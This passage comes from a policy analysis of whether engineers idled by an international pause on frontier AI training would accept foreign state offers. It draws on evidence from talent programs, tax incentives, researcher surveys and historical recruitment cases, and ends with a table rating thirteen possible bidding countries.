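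The leading American companies now keep much of their best work secret. If a professor leaves Stanford for OpenAI and stops publishing, the number of NeurIPS authors in the United States falls, even though the professor still works there. Secrecy could therefore explain some of the fall in the US share, since DeepSeek and other Chinese companies continued to publish. The Carnegie figures cannot show how large this effect is.

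DeepSeek's author lists come closer to the right group, because they name people who built the models. But Johnston and Zegart found no affiliation for 85 of the 356 authors. The first version of their work, Stanford HAI's *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base* (2025), took career histories from a catalogue of research publications, which would miss an engineer who had never written a paper. Those 85 may include some of the people a government would most want to hire.

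### Who accepted China's awards for young researchers

The most detailed evidence on a state program itself covers scientists in general. In 2023 Dongbo Shi, Weichen Liu and Yanbo Wang published a study in *Science* of the young researchers' track of the Thousand Talents Plan. They compared people from the first four groups of winners, chosen between 2011 and 2013, with 73 who turned the award down and stayed abroad. Axios' *China talent program increased young scientists' productivity, study says* (2023) gives the number who accepted as 339. The Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' *Evaluating the Success of China’s “Young Thousand Talents” STEM Recruitment Program* gives 399, along with these figures for the period before the offer:

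| | Accepted | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Papers per year | 2.39 | 2.93 |
| Had a faculty post abroad | 14% | 89% |
| Research grants per year | $4,439 | $30,365 |

Those who accepted were in the top 15 percent of early-career researchers in the United States with Chinese surnames, but most worked in someone else's laboratory. Those who refused were in the top 10 percent and usually had their own laboratories. According to Inside Higher Ed, Wang said the program was much less attractive to the very best researchers, who could already get funding abroad.

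The award therefore worked best when it offered something the scientist lacked. An engineer with access to thousands of chips is in a similar position to the professors who refused it, while a postdoctoral researcher with ideas but little computing power is more like those who accepted.

### What recruits achieved after they returned

Shi and colleagues also compared each recruit with a scientist of similar education and early performance who had stayed in academia abroad. Over the seven years after recruitment, the recruits published 27 percent more papers than their matches, and 144 percent more as last author, the position that usually goes to the head of a laboratory.

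Funding and staff explain much of the difference. Once Shi and colleagues allowed for funding and team size, the recruits had 1.4 times as many last-author papers as their counterparts, down from 2.4 times. They had barely more papers in total. Shi and colleagues found the largest gains in chemistry, the life sciences and engineering, and none in mathematics or theoretical physics. Training large AI models also requires expensive equipment, so AI may be closer to chemistry than to mathematics, although the study did not test this.

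The results are based on papers, which are a crude measure of a scientist's value. The sample includes only recruits who had spent at least five years in China, so it leaves out anyone who returned and soon left again. The comparison group consisted of academics. In AI, many of the strongest people leave universities for companies, so a comparison with those who remained would make the recruits look better than they are.

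In a preliminary draft, *Bootstrapping Science?*, Ash, Cai and colleagues (2022) got a different result for winners from 2011 to 2017. Recruits' output fell for about three years after they moved and then recovered, with no net gain over six years. But their new colleagues gained about 0.6 of a paper each in the long run.

### Attempts to measure additionality

None of this shows how many recruits would have returned to China anyway. The best test would compare applicants who narrowly won an award with those who narrowly missed one, but the government did not publish the names of unsuccessful applicants. Ash and colleagues count 16,190 applications to the young researchers' track and 3,589 winners, of whom 3,083 (86 percent) took up their posts. That rate is high, but applicants who already planned to return would also have accepted.

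Many of the recruits might have returned to China even without being recruited. About 39 percent had earned their doctorates there and had typically gone abroad for a few years of research afterwards, and some of them probably always meant to return.

*Economic Incentives and the Quality of Return Migrant Scholars* (Jia and Fleisher, 2020) uses data on 953 people hired by China's top mathematics departments between 2000 and 2017. After the young researchers' track began in 2011, the share of new hires with doctorates from the world's top 50 departments outside China nearly tripled. At the universities in the C9 League, China's most elite group, it nearly quadrupled from about 7 percent.

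This is the best evidence that the Chinese program changed who came. The increase remained after Jia and Fleisher accounted for economic growth and differences between universities. But a rise after 2011 could also reflect other improvements in Chinese universities that began around the same time. Two C9 departments that had not recruited any award winners by 2016 also hired researchers with much stronger publication records after 2011. The awards may also have steered some people who were returning anyway toward the C9.

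Jia and Fleisher also found that mathematicians already working in departments that received award winners had about 15 percent lower output than similar mathematicians elsewhere. Ash and colleagues found the opposite across all fields, so the effect on colleagues may depend on the field.

Malaysia's Returning Expert Program allowed a much cleaner test. It offers Malaysians abroad a flat 15 percent income tax rate for five years and tax relief on two cars. In 2011 and 2012, officials were about 50 percentage points more likely to approve applicants who had worked abroad for at least a certain number of years. The threshold was secret, so applicants could not aim for it. *Global Migration of Talent and Tax Incentives* (Del Carpio, Ozden and colleagues, 2016) compared applicants just above and just below it.

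Approval was 50 percentage points more likely just above the threshold. If people there were also 20 points more likely to return, each approval would have raised the chance of returning by 20/50, or 40 percentage points. The estimated effect was roughly that large for applicants who already had a job offer in Malaysia. For those without one, approval made no statistically significant difference. Del Carpio and colleagues suggest that this second group had strong personal reasons to go home, which a tax break would not change.

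Additionality is the share of returnees who would not have returned without approval, so it differs from the 40 points. If 80 of every 100 approved applicants with job offers returned, and approval made the difference for 40 of them, additionality would be 50 percent.

Italy's tax break for returning citizens had a smaller effect in proportion to its size. *Tax Incentives and Return Migration*, a 2026 study, found that letting people keep 1 percent more of their income raised return migration by slightly less than 1 percent (an elasticity just below one). If that held for larger changes, a tax break that left people with 20 percent more income would raise the number of returnees from 100 to just under 120, and at least five in six of them would have come anyway. But the scheme could still pay for itself if enough returnees stayed after the tax break ended.

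The evidence on visas comes from asking the people who got them. In *Global Talent visa evaluation*, Ames, Jensen and colleagues (2024) surveyed 4,025 holders of the UK's Global Talent visa in 2023. Of these, 43 percent said they would have come to Britain on another visa if this one had not been available, and a third said they would have applied to another country. Taken literally, these answers mean that at most 57 percent came because of the visa. But people are often wrong about what they would have done, and two-thirds of those surveyed worked in academia.

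### Jobs, family and US visa policy

State programs therefore seem to have had some effect on people who needed a laboratory or already had a job offer. They seem to have contributed much less to the rise in China's share of NeurIPS authors from 27 to 41 percent, because the young researchers' track brought about 3,000 people to China in seven years, across all the sciences, and few of them probably worked on AI.

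Jobs are a better explanation. Ma said China had built a "formidable" AI industry with pay now "pretty comparable" to Silicon Valley's, The News International reported. Stan reports that Chinese AI and chip companies are giving engineers shares to keep them. Sheehan and Zhuang add that China offered few chances to work at the frontier of the field five or ten years ago, but graduates can now do so without moving abroad or working in a second language. The Chinese state helped build that industry, more through investment and industrial policy than through awards to individuals.

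US policy probably also kept some people in China. From 2018, Chinese students faced long visa delays and talk of a ban, and in 2020 the United States barred some graduate students and researchers from entering. Chinese enrollment at US universities peaked at 372,000 in 2019, according to the Quincy Institute's *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest*. The pandemic closed borders soon afterwards, so the effect of visa policy is hard to isolate. The latest restrictions may not show up in the data yet, because many of the researchers in the Carnegie study decided where to study or work years ago, IANS notes.

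The University of Virginia's *Artificial Intelligence Knowledge Supply Chain* finds that US retention of top AI researchers has fallen steadily since 2009, a year after the Thousand Talents Plan began and long before the visa delays. It also finds that, among the leading AI research countries, Saudi Arabia and South Korea are the only US allies not losing more researchers than they gain. This is consistent with Saudi Arabia's heavy spending on recruitment, but does not prove that the spending was the cause.

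Family is the hardest influence to measure because career histories do not record a sick parent or a child starting school. Jia and Fleisher cite a 2011 study by John Gibson and David McKenzie, which found that family and lifestyle strongly influenced very highly skilled people's decisions to return home, while differences in income mattered much less.

The programs may have had a larger indirect effect through teaching. Ash and colleagues found that after returning to China, recruits worked more with junior researchers there, often as heads of laboratories. A professor who returned in 2012 could have taught several engineers who never left the country and later built DeepSeek's models. Those engineers count as home-grown in the Carnegie and Hoover data, so neither study can show how many of them owed their training to a state program.

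## Which idled engineers would accept a foreign offer

An engineer idled by a pause could not keep the old job, and so would compare a foreign offer with the best lawful job at home. Past recruitment programs are therefore an imperfect guide. Most of the scientists who refused China's award for young researchers had faculty posts to stay in, and some might have accepted if those posts had disappeared.

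### What the engineer would compare

Economists often describe such a choice in terms of the lowest salary a person would accept. In the version that Kleven, Landais and colleagues (2013) set out in *Migration and Wage Effects of Taxing Top Earners*, a worker moves only if a foreign employer will pay at least this much:

minimum foreign salary = (take-home pay at home + yearly cost of moving) ÷ (1 − foreign tax rate)

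The cost of moving can include everything except pay, such as distance from family, duller work, the risk of prosecution and moral objections. Each counts as the extra yearly pay that would make up for it. The total is negative for an engineer who would prefer to move if the pay were equal.

Suppose an engineer earns $1 million a year in California, keeps $600,000 after 40 percent tax, and would want an extra $200,000 a year after tax to live abroad. An employer in a country with a 20 percent tax rate would have to offer $1 million for the engineer to keep $800,000. If a pause ended the California job and the best lawful alternative paid $400,000, the engineer would keep $240,000 at home and need $440,000 abroad, so an offer of $550,000 would be enough.

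The work itself would be a reason to move only if the foreign job offered something the pause had stopped at home. A state bound by the pause could not lawfully offer frontier training either, so it would have to compete by offering money, residence rights and better versions of the work that was still lawful everywhere. A state outside the agreement could let the engineer continue the same work as before if it had enough chips.

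An engineer's family ties would mostly stay the same during a pause, but they would count for less if the pause was expected to be long. Few people would move their children to another continent to avoid one idle year. More might do so to avoid a ten-year halt, which would take up much of a career.

The legal risk of accepting would rise sharply if the job involved research that the agreement prohibits, but not if it involved building medical software. Engineers' beliefs about a pause could lead them to accept or refuse. Some of the AI company employees who signed July's letter on pacing AI might refuse to help another country continue development, although they asked only for tools that would make a slowdown possible. An engineer who believes that a pause is delaying cures for diseases might feel justified in joining a foreign laboratory.

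### What AI researchers said in 2019

The most detailed survey of where AI researchers would move is now seven years old. *Skilled and Mobile* (Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues, 2021) reports answers from 524 researchers with papers at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. They were 17 percent of the 3,030 researchers contacted in September and October 2019. Of the respondents, 209 lived in the United States.

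They were shown a list of ten countries, minus their own, and chose those to which they had a greater than 25 percent chance of moving within three years:

| Destination | Share of non-residents who chose it |
|---|---|
| United States | 58% |
| United Kingdom | 35% |
| Canada | 28% |
| Switzerland | 25% |
| France | 16% |
| China | 10% |

*The Immigration Preferences of Top AI Researchers* (Zwetsloot, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), a companion report on the same survey, found that China appealed to about half of the respondents with a first degree from a Chinese university and to around 5 percent of the others. A Chinese offer to idled engineers would therefore be most likely to succeed with people who grew up in China.

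These answers overstate how many people would move. Of the respondents in the United States, 37 percent did not expect to move anywhere, and the other 63 percent put their chance of moving to at least one country above 25 percent. If they had judged their chances correctly, at least 16 percent of the whole group (0.63 × 0.25) would have left within three years. But only 13 of the 100 Chinese-origin researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed had left US institutions after six years. The two groups differ, and the pandemic kept many people where they were, but the gap is a reason to discount stated plans. Emigration is normally slow. *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (2025) found that share by tracking graduates for up to 15 years after their doctorates.

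Zwetsloot and colleagues also asked what mattered in a decision to move, and respondents could choose as many factors as they liked:

| Factor | Share who called it important |
|---|---|
| Professional opportunities and environment | 91% |
| Lifestyle and culture | 79% |
| Political climate of the destination | 66% |
| Personal relations | 60% |
| Easy immigration or incentives in the destination | 47% |
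| Immigration difficulties in the current country | 24% |

The survey didn't list pay as a separate option. Some respondents may have counted it under professional opportunities and others under incentives, so the results can't show how pay compares with interesting work. They also can't show how much each factor mattered, since a mild preference and a decisive one both counted as a single choice.

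Good research alone does not attract people to a country. Zwetsloot and colleagues cite a 2012 survey of 2,314 readers of the journal *Nature*, in which more than 60 percent expected China to have the best biological and physical science by 2020, but only 8 percent said they would move there.

There seems to be no newer survey that asks AI researchers the same questions. The closest recent one is of young biomedical scientists. *Before the Exodus?* (Azoulay, Sadun and Scur, 2026) surveyed 916 of them soon after the US government disrupted science funding in early 2025. The share who said they were likely to stay in the United States was 21 percentage points lower than the share who recalled feeling that way six months earlier. Intentions can evidently change fast when research jobs are in danger, as they would be under a pause. But the comparison relies on respondents' memories of their earlier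 views, and many who said they might go will have stayed.

Grabowska, Reinold and Rahimli (2026) surveyed skilled non-EU migrants in Austria, Germany, the Netherlands and Poland. They argue that AI opportunities are a motive for moving, separate from wages. But their respondents had already moved, so the survey can't show how many people with the same motive stayed at home.

Data on actual moves are mixed. Interface's *Talent in, Talent out* (2026), which uses public career profiles, reports that the share of US workers' job switches that were to jobs abroad rose from just under 3 percent in 2021 to nearly 6 percent in 2025. It also finds that more AI specialists now move from the United States to Europe than the other way. Yet worldwide, AI specialists' moves between countries fell by 12 percent in 2025, according to BCG's *Global Mobility Has Slowed, but the Race for AI Talent Has Not*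 (2026).

### How strongly high earners respond to tax relief

Tax changes provide better evidence on the effect of pay, because they start on a known date and economists can count how many people move afterwards. Economists usually report the result as an elasticity, as in the study of Italy's tax break for returning citizens. If a government cuts a tax rate from 50 to 45 percent, people keep 10 percent more of each dollar, 55 cents instead of 50. With an elasticity of 1, the number of people also rises by 10 percent, so a country with 100 foreign engineers would then have about 110.

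In 1991, Denmark began taxing newly arrived foreign researchers and highly paid experts at about 30 percent for up to three years, when high earners normally paid about 55 percent. Researchers qualified at any salary, but others had to earn roughly as much as the top 1 percent of Danes. Kleven and colleagues excluded the researchers and compared foreigners just above the salary threshold with those just below it. The number above it doubled relative to the number below, which implies an elasticity of migration between 1.5 and 2.

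Danes living abroad could also use the scheme, but it had almost no effect on whether they came home. The tax break lowered eligible foreigners' salaries by 5 to 10 percent, because employers could offer less and still attract them. If a state offers engineers tax relief, part of the benefit may therefore go to their new employers.

Inventors resemble AI engineers more than high earners in general do. *Taxation and the International Mobility of Inventors* (Akcigit, Baslandze and Stantcheva, 2015) used patent records from 1977 to 2000 to follow inventors in eight rich countries, including the United States, Japan and Germany. It compared "superstars", the 1 percent with the most cited patents, with less cited inventors, who were less affected by top tax rates. The number of foreign superstars in a country had an elasticity of about 1, and the number of native superstars only about 0.03. The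 Danish scheme, which did cover researchers, raised the foreign share of inventors in Denmark with an elasticity of 0.7.

Natives respond so little because nearly all of them stay at home whatever the tax rate. In the model that Akcigit and colleagues used, a person's elasticity is a fixed sensitivity to pay multiplied by the chance that the person would live abroad. With a sensitivity of 1, an inventor who is 97 percent likely to stay at home has an elasticity of 0.03. If a pause cut the chance of staying to 70 percent, the elasticity would be 0.3, ten times as high. Nobody has tested this on idled engineers, but it explains why people who ignore tax rates in normal times might respond to them during a pause.

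Inventors were much less sensitive to a country's tax rate if their company did a large share of its research there, which suggests that some stayed for their colleagues and projects. A pause could break up those projects. Inventors at multinational companies were more sensitive to taxes, perhaps because they could move without changing employer.

Several other schemes had large effects. When the Netherlands expanded its tax break for skilled migrants in 2012, the elasticity was between 1.6 and 2.7, according to the University of Amsterdam (2024). The country later shortened the relief for some migrants without warning. Giarola, Marie and colleagues found in *Tax-Induced Emigration* that the resulting departures came from the top 1 percent of earners, and they detected no response below the 95th percentile. Frontier engineers would be in that top group in most countries, so a government that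 attracted them with tax relief might lose them when the relief ended.

Italians living abroad responded much more to their country's tax break than Danes did to theirs. *Tax Incentives and Return Migration* found that the Italian response extended across the upper half of earners. How much a tax break draws people home therefore seems to depend a good deal on the country and the scheme.

An elasticity also does not measure how many engineers would have moved to a country anyway. If only five frontier engineers would have done so, relief that doubled the number would bring five more.

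### Visa holders who lose their jobs

Foreign engineers in the United States would feel the most pressure. Once their employment ends, those on H-1B or O-1 visas have up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change status or leave, or less if their permitted stay runs out sooner. They can apply to remain as visitors, but visitors can't work.

A well-known engineer could normally find a new sponsor in that time, but during a pause, hundreds of others might be looking for the same lawful jobs. A Canadian work permit takes about a month once a company applies, and the UK's Global Talent visa takes two to three months, so an engineer bound for London might have to wait elsewhere first. Chinese or Indian citizens could go home immediately without a visa, which would give their own governments an advantage in bidding for them.

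The deadline for engineers on temporary visas starts when their job ends, so a company that kept idled staff on its payroll during a pause, as Anthropic did when it moved people to security work in November, would give them more time. Permanent residents and citizens have no deadline. Zwetsloot and colleagues report that half of the US AI workforce was born abroad, but many of those people have permanent status, and there is no good count of frontier engineers on temporary visas.

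In 2019, about 40 percent of US respondents with a first degree from another country said that immigration difficulties were affecting their thinking about a move. An earlier survey, which Zwetsloot and colleagues also cite, asked people with AI doctorates from US universities who had left the country why they left. A third called the immigration system highly relevant, compared with 58 percent for job opportunities abroad and 57 percent for family and friends.

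Recent interviews suggest that Chinese researchers still have the same worries. A doctoral student in Texas told Nikkei Asia (republished by KrASIA) that about 30 percent of the AI researchers around them return to China. That is three times the rate in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample. However, it is one student's impression, and students have fewer ties to the United States than established researchers. A student at Princeton was considering ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, partly out of distrust of the US government. Yao Shunyu, a prominent OpenAI researcher, has already left to become chief AI scientist at Tencent, a large Chinese technology company. These approaches came from companies rather than states, and one succeeded and the other looked attractive before any pause.

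### Engineers with valuable shares

Engineers whose shares have made them rich are at the other extreme. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year. In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Altman had an interest in making a rival look desperate, and few people can have received offers that large. But even the average OpenAI award, which comes every year, was more than twice the $700,000 in subsidies that Shenzhen offers returnees.

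Anthropic's staff became much richer on paper in November 2026. The company sold shares at $83 in its November 19 listing, and the first day's closing price valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press. The shares fell below $83 within a week, but by December 4 they were trading about 45 percent above the offer price, Fortune reported. An employee's 100,000 shares would have been worth $8.3 million at the offer price and about $12 million on December 4.

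An engineer with $12 million could wait out a pause, retire or start a company, so another $500,000 a year would have little effect on the decision to move abroad. The same wealth would make it easy to move for other reasons. A rich engineer who badly wanted to keep training large models could afford a pay cut and two homes, and might care mostly about how many chips a foreign laboratory had.

A pause could cut share values, because investors are paying for growth that depends partly on better models. The companies could still sell access to their existing models and would save the cost of training new ones, so how far share values would fall is hard to guess. If Anthropic's share price halved from its December 4 level, the employee with 100,000 shares would still have about $6 million. A recent recruit with few shares would lose much less money but might be more willing to leave.

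Company shares would affect when engineers accept a foreign offer. Staff often can't sell their shares for up to six months after a listing, so a pause during that period could shrink their wealth before they could sell. Companies also hand over promised shares gradually, and people who leave early lose the shares they haven't yet received. If the share price fell, they would lose less by leaving, which would make a foreign offer easier to accept.

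### Offers of illegal work

Many engineers who would accept a lawful job abroad would refuse to do restricted research there, since most people avoid serious crimes even when the pay is good. Scher informally guesses that criminal bans would cut frontier research effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level, which is consistent with this.

The support for that figure is weak. Scher bases it on general reasons why people and companies obey the law, including prison, social stigma and the loss of investment, rather than on a survey, a model or a comparable ban. Total effort would also fall if investors withdrew their money, even if every engineer still wanted to work, so 1 to 10 percent is not an estimate of the share of engineers who would break the law.

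Scher adds that the result depends on whether people believe the ban will be enforced. Scher cites a 2013 review of deterrence by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, which finds that the chance of being caught deters people more than the length of the sentence. An engineer working secretly in California would run a high risk of being caught. An engineer who had moved to a state outside the agreement to work for its government might run almost no risk while they stayed there. The main penalty could be that they couldn't safely visit home.

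Enforcement could also make engineers suspicious of foreign offers. Scher suggests sting operations in which officials pose as recruiters for a secret project, so an engineer could not be sure that a message from abroad was genuine. Scher also suggests asylum for whistleblowers' families and rewards for whistleblowers, modeled on a US financial program that pays 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects. An engineer who joined a secret team would have to trust every colleague not to report it. These measures would do little to deter someone from joining a project that a foreign government ran openly.

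### How many engineers might move

Multiplying four numbers gives a rough estimate of how many engineers would accept: the technical staff at the top companies, the share whom a pause idles, the share of those whom foreign states approach, and the share of those who accept. The staff figure in this example, 5,000, is Scher and colleagues' estimate. The percentages are hypothetical, chosen to show how the result changes.

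| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Share idled | 60% | 80% |
| Share of idled engineers approached | 30% | 60% |
| Share of those approached who accept | 5% | 20% |
| People moving | 45 | 480 |

The high result is almost eleven times the low one. The acceptance rate accounts for more of that gap than the other two shares, and it is also the hardest to estimate. Sheehan and Zhuang's 10 percent figure is a return rate among people with ties to China, not the rate at which people accept offers. Recruiters would also choose people who seemed likely to accept, so the acceptance rate could be higher if they approached fewer people.

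Forty-five people would be hard to notice in migration statistics. About 1.5 percent of highly skilled people worldwide changed country in 2025, according to BCG. At that rate, 75 of the 5,000 would move in an ordinary year, mostly for reasons unrelated to state bids.

Even a small number of engineers could matter to the state that received them. The low case of 45 would supply three teams the size of Falcon's, which had 14 authors, and the high case would supply about as many people as the 470 whom OpenAI credits for GPT-5. But if six states split the 45 equally, each would get only seven or eight, who might all specialize in the same part of the work.

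## Which countries would bid during a pause

A state might hire an idled engineer to continue development that the pause prohibits, to staff work that is still lawful, to have a team ready when the pause ends, or, if it has no use for the engineer, to keep them away from a rival.

### One engineer and four employers

Suppose an engineer in California has spent five years keeping training runs stable across tens of thousands of chips, and a pause makes that work unlawful. Four governments each offer a three-year contract at a national institute, with the title "principal researcher in large-scale computing" and $1 million a year. The contracts are identical, but the reasons for offering them differ:

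| Why the state hires | What the engineer does there | Effect on the pause |
|---|---|---|
| To continue prohibited development | Trains a model above the agreed limit | Breaks the pause, or undermines it if the state never joined |
| To staff lawful work | Makes weather forecasting models train faster | None, unless the state changes the work |
| To hold a team ready | Teaches, plans and practices on small models | Lets the state restart large training sooner than others |
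| To deny the engineer to a rival | Almost anything lawful | Helps, but may alarm the rival |

Weather forecasting requires many of the same skills as the forbidden work, because a large weather model also has to run across many chips without failing. The state could therefore make a harmless job dangerous by changing the data and the size of the training run, without changing the contract. Outsiders would learn more from the number of chips the institute has and whether the engineer can talk about the work than from the contract.

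A rich state could afford to keep a team ready. Twenty engineers paid $1 million a year each would cost $200 million over a ten-year pause. Their knowledge would also become outdated more slowly than usual, because a successful pause would stop frontier AI from advancing. But neighbors that learned of the team might assemble their own, and each would then have less to fear from the pause collapsing.

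A state that hired 200 engineers to keep them from a rival would have assembled the team it feared the rival would build. Denial carries this risk even though it seems the safest motive for hiring, since an engineer teaching undergraduates in Ottawa is not training a model for anyone else.

### German rocket engineers after 1945

The United States and the Soviet Union both recruited engineers behind Germany's V-2 missile after the Second World War. *Physicists as reparations?* (Hagmann, 2023) explains that the American motives were known as "exploitation" and "denial". The United States wanted to catch up in fields where Germany was ahead, but as the Cold War set in, its main aim became keeping scientists from the Soviet Union. Between May 1945 and December 1952, 642 foreign specialists entered the country under Project Paperclip and related programs.

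American efforts to keep scientists from the Soviet Union extended well beyond rocketry. A secret list from 1949 named Austrians whose return home "should be forestalled at all costs", because Vienna lay inside the Soviet zone. It included the physicists Lise Meitner and Erwin Schrödinger. In June 1953, the program also brought over Editha Karl-Kroupa, a specialist in radioactive elements, before it had found her a job. Most government laboratories were not interested, and officials wrote to more than 20 companies before the chemical company Monsanto hired her the following January. Bringing her over before finding her work makes more sense if part of the aim was to keep her from working for another country.

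The U.S. armed services hoped to use German expertise against Japan, while the State Department mainly wanted to prevent a revival of German power, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Project Paperclip*. A state that hired AI engineers during a pause could be similarly divided. Its science ministry might want medical research, while its defense ministry might want a team in reserve.

The Soviet Union offered high salaries, food rations and the chance to stay in Germany, but few of the leading rocket engineers accepted. Smithsonian magazine's *The Rest of the Rocket Scientists* quotes one engineer who was "mortally afraid of the Soviets" and doubted that Britain could afford the team. Helmut Gröttrup, an expert on the V-2's flight controls, accepted the Soviet offer for $1,250 a month and a spacious house.

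The Soviet government soon broke its promise. Early in the morning of October 22, 1946, soldiers came to the homes of German specialists and put them on trains to Russia. They took as many as 7,000 people, including families. About 500 of these were rocket engineers and their relatives. Gröttrup's group helped launch V-2s in 1947, but then lost access to important projects and spent years on an isolated island. Gröttrup got home in November 1953.

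Historians disagree about how much German recruits contributed to Soviet rocketry. Smithsonian magazine concludes that they did not design Sputnik or its rocket but that their ideas sped up the work of Soviet designers. The recruits helped the Soviet Union copy an existing rocket but had much less chance to help build a new one, because the Soviets did not trust them.

### Project Raven

A job can change after recruits arrive, as it did in Project Raven. In 2009 the UAE hired CyberPoint, a Baltimore contractor, to help it build an equivalent of the US National Security Agency. *Prosecuting Project Raven* (Van Grack and Folio, 2021) reports that CyberPoint obtained an American export license and staffed the project with more than a dozen former US intelligence operatives.

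Officially, the project defended the UAE against terrorism, but new staff learned in a second briefing that the real work was hacking. They first targeted the Islamic State, and later also foreign governments, journalists and human rights activists. In late 2015 an Emirati company, DarkMatter, took over the project. Some of the Americans left, while others stayed without the new license CyberPoint had warned them they needed.

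In 2021 three of those who stayed agreed to pay $1.685 million to avoid a trial. Fox Business' *Ex-US intelligence operatives in UAE hacking case to cooperate with FBI* reported that former staff said they had thought the work was legal because their superiors told them the US government had approved it.

A state could move AI engineers from lawful to prohibited work in the same way. An engineer who came to build hospital software might agree to make its training more efficient, then to test the method on a general-purpose model, and then to train a larger one. By then the engineer's home and children's schooling might depend on the job, which would make it tempting to believe a manager who said inspectors had approved the work. The UAE was a close partner of the United States throughout Project Raven, so friendly relations do not guarantee that a recruit's work will remain acceptable.

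### Former ASML engineers in China

China's attempt to build its own advanced chipmaking machines is the closest recent parallel to a state hiring experts to continue work that others want to stop. Only the Dutch company ASML makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which etch the circuits of the most advanced chips and cost about $250 million each. ASML has never sold one to a customer in China, and the United States has pressed the Netherlands since 2018 to block such sales.

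Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a team of former ASML engineers had built a prototype in a secure laboratory in Shenzhen. China began a drive to recruit chip experts abroad in 2019, with signing bonuses starting at the level reported for Qiming. One veteran received an identity card in a false name along with the bonus, and found former colleagues inside also using aliases. Many recruits were recently retired engineers born in China, who knew sensitive details but faced fewer professional constraints than current staff.

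Two people with knowledge of the project said copying the machine would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans. About 100 recent graduates took apart and reassembled components while cameras filmed their desks. A few experienced people can therefore make a large group of beginners much more useful.

The recruits could not supply everything the project needed. The prototype, completed in early 2025, produced the right kind of light but no working chips, largely because China struggled to obtain precise optics like those of the German company Zeiss. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Those dates are nine and eleven years after the recruitment drive began. In a 2026 update, Reuters still described the machine as years from production.

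No treaty bars China from building EUV machines, so its project is more like development by a state outside a pause than cheating by a member. Still, a member might use similar secrecy to hide recruits. The project also shows that a country short of chips might first recruit people who can make them.

### What a recruited team would need

AI engineers can develop many new methods with little hardware. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Barnett estimates that eight H100s would have been enough to develop about half of the methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Barnett, who also worked on the draft treaty, used the original papers on 36 innovations in pretraining, the main early stage of training, to estimate the total computation and the hardware behind each one.

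One of these was the transformer, the 2017 design on which nearly all language models are based. Its experiments took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which eight H100s running at 40 percent of their rated speed could complete in less than four hours. ZeRO, a method of splitting training across many chips, took almost no computation in total but required hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s, because researchers can't tell from a few chips whether such a method works on many.

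The amount of hardware used to develop new methods has grown about 2.1-fold a year. If that continues, the median innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s. At the price Scher and colleagues give, these would cost about $31 million, which many governments could afford. But the draft treaty allows no more than 16 H100s outside monitored facilities.

These figures are rough. Papers seldom describe failed experiments, so the true amount of computation was higher, but researchers with few chips would use them more carefully. Barnett also left out the later stages of training and the private methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

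A small team with eight H100 chips would be very hard to find. According to Stanford HAI, the world had the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, so the team would have about one in every two million. Scher knows of no method that could reliably detect every cluster of that size. But the team would need a much larger cluster to learn which of its ideas worked in a large model. Fourteen engineers, the number credited with the first Falcon models, would have about half a chip each if they shared eight chips, and 71 each if they shared 1,000.

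A state with engineers but few chips would therefore gain less than one with both. It could try to rent computing power abroad, since many large systems are available remotely (*Trends in AI Supercomputers*, 2025). During a pause, though, the owners of most of those systems would be under inspection, so chips on a state's own territory would be worth more than usual.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022, 72 percent of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, leaving 18 percent for all other countries. If that share held for all 17.1 million H100s, those countries would have about three million, far more than a recruited team would need. But five American companies own 71 percent of the world's AI computing power, some of it in data centers abroad. A government might have to seize those chips to use them for prohibited training.

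### Thirteen possible bidders

The ratings below are inferences, not measurements or reports of what governments plan. Except where noted in the table, they assume a pause that both the United States and China support. "Money" means what the state could readily spend on engineers, and "chips" means what a state-backed team could probably use now.

| Country | Likeliest motive | Money | Chips | Relevant past conduct | Likely treaty status |
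|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Lawful work and a ready team; continued development if outside | High | High | Large talent programs; secret hiring of ASML veterans | Founding member, or the pause soon fails |
| United States | Denial | High | High | Project Paperclip; visas for Soviet scientists | Founding member, or the pause soon fails |
| UAE | A ready team | High | Medium | Falcon; Project Raven | Joins under US pressure |
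| Saudi Arabia | Lawful work and a ready team | High | Medium | Created Humain | Joins under US pressure |
| UK | Lawful work, especially safety and inspection | Medium | Low | Openly headhunts researchers | Joins early |
| Canada | Lawful work | Medium | Low | Courted H-1B holders and US academics | Joins early |
| France | Lawful work, perhaps a ready team | Medium | Low | Recruited German scientists after 1945 | Joins after bargaining |
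| Japan | Lawful work | Medium | Low | Funds posts for foreign academics | Joins |
| South Korea | Lawful work, perhaps a ready team | Medium | Medium | Long-term grants for foreign scientists | Joins |
| Singapore | Lawful work | Medium | Low | Flexible visa for high earners | Joins |
| India | Lawful work and a ready team | Medium | Low | Built nuclear weapons outside the main treaty | Uncertain |
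| Israel | A ready team | Medium | Low | Never joined the main nuclear treaty | Uncertain |
| Russia | Continued development in secret | Medium | Low | Soviet deportation of German engineers | Uncertain, and might join without complying |

China has fewer chips than the United States but plenty for a recruited team. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of China's total, which implies a total of about two million. In November 2026 the US government approved sales of Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, according to Arab News' *US approved sale of Nvidia, AMD chips to Chinese companies, FT reports* (2026). China also has experienced teams at companies such as DeepSeek, so it would probably bid for specialists in the areas where those teams are weakest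 rather than for AI engineers in general.

The United States already has most of the engineers a pause would leave without work, so it could deny them to other countries mainly by keeping them. It could pay them to inspect AI companies or do safety research, and let visa holders stay longer than 60 days after losing a job. A 1992 law that offered visas to Soviet scientists is a precedent. But the government has been making it harder for companies to hire skilled foreigners.

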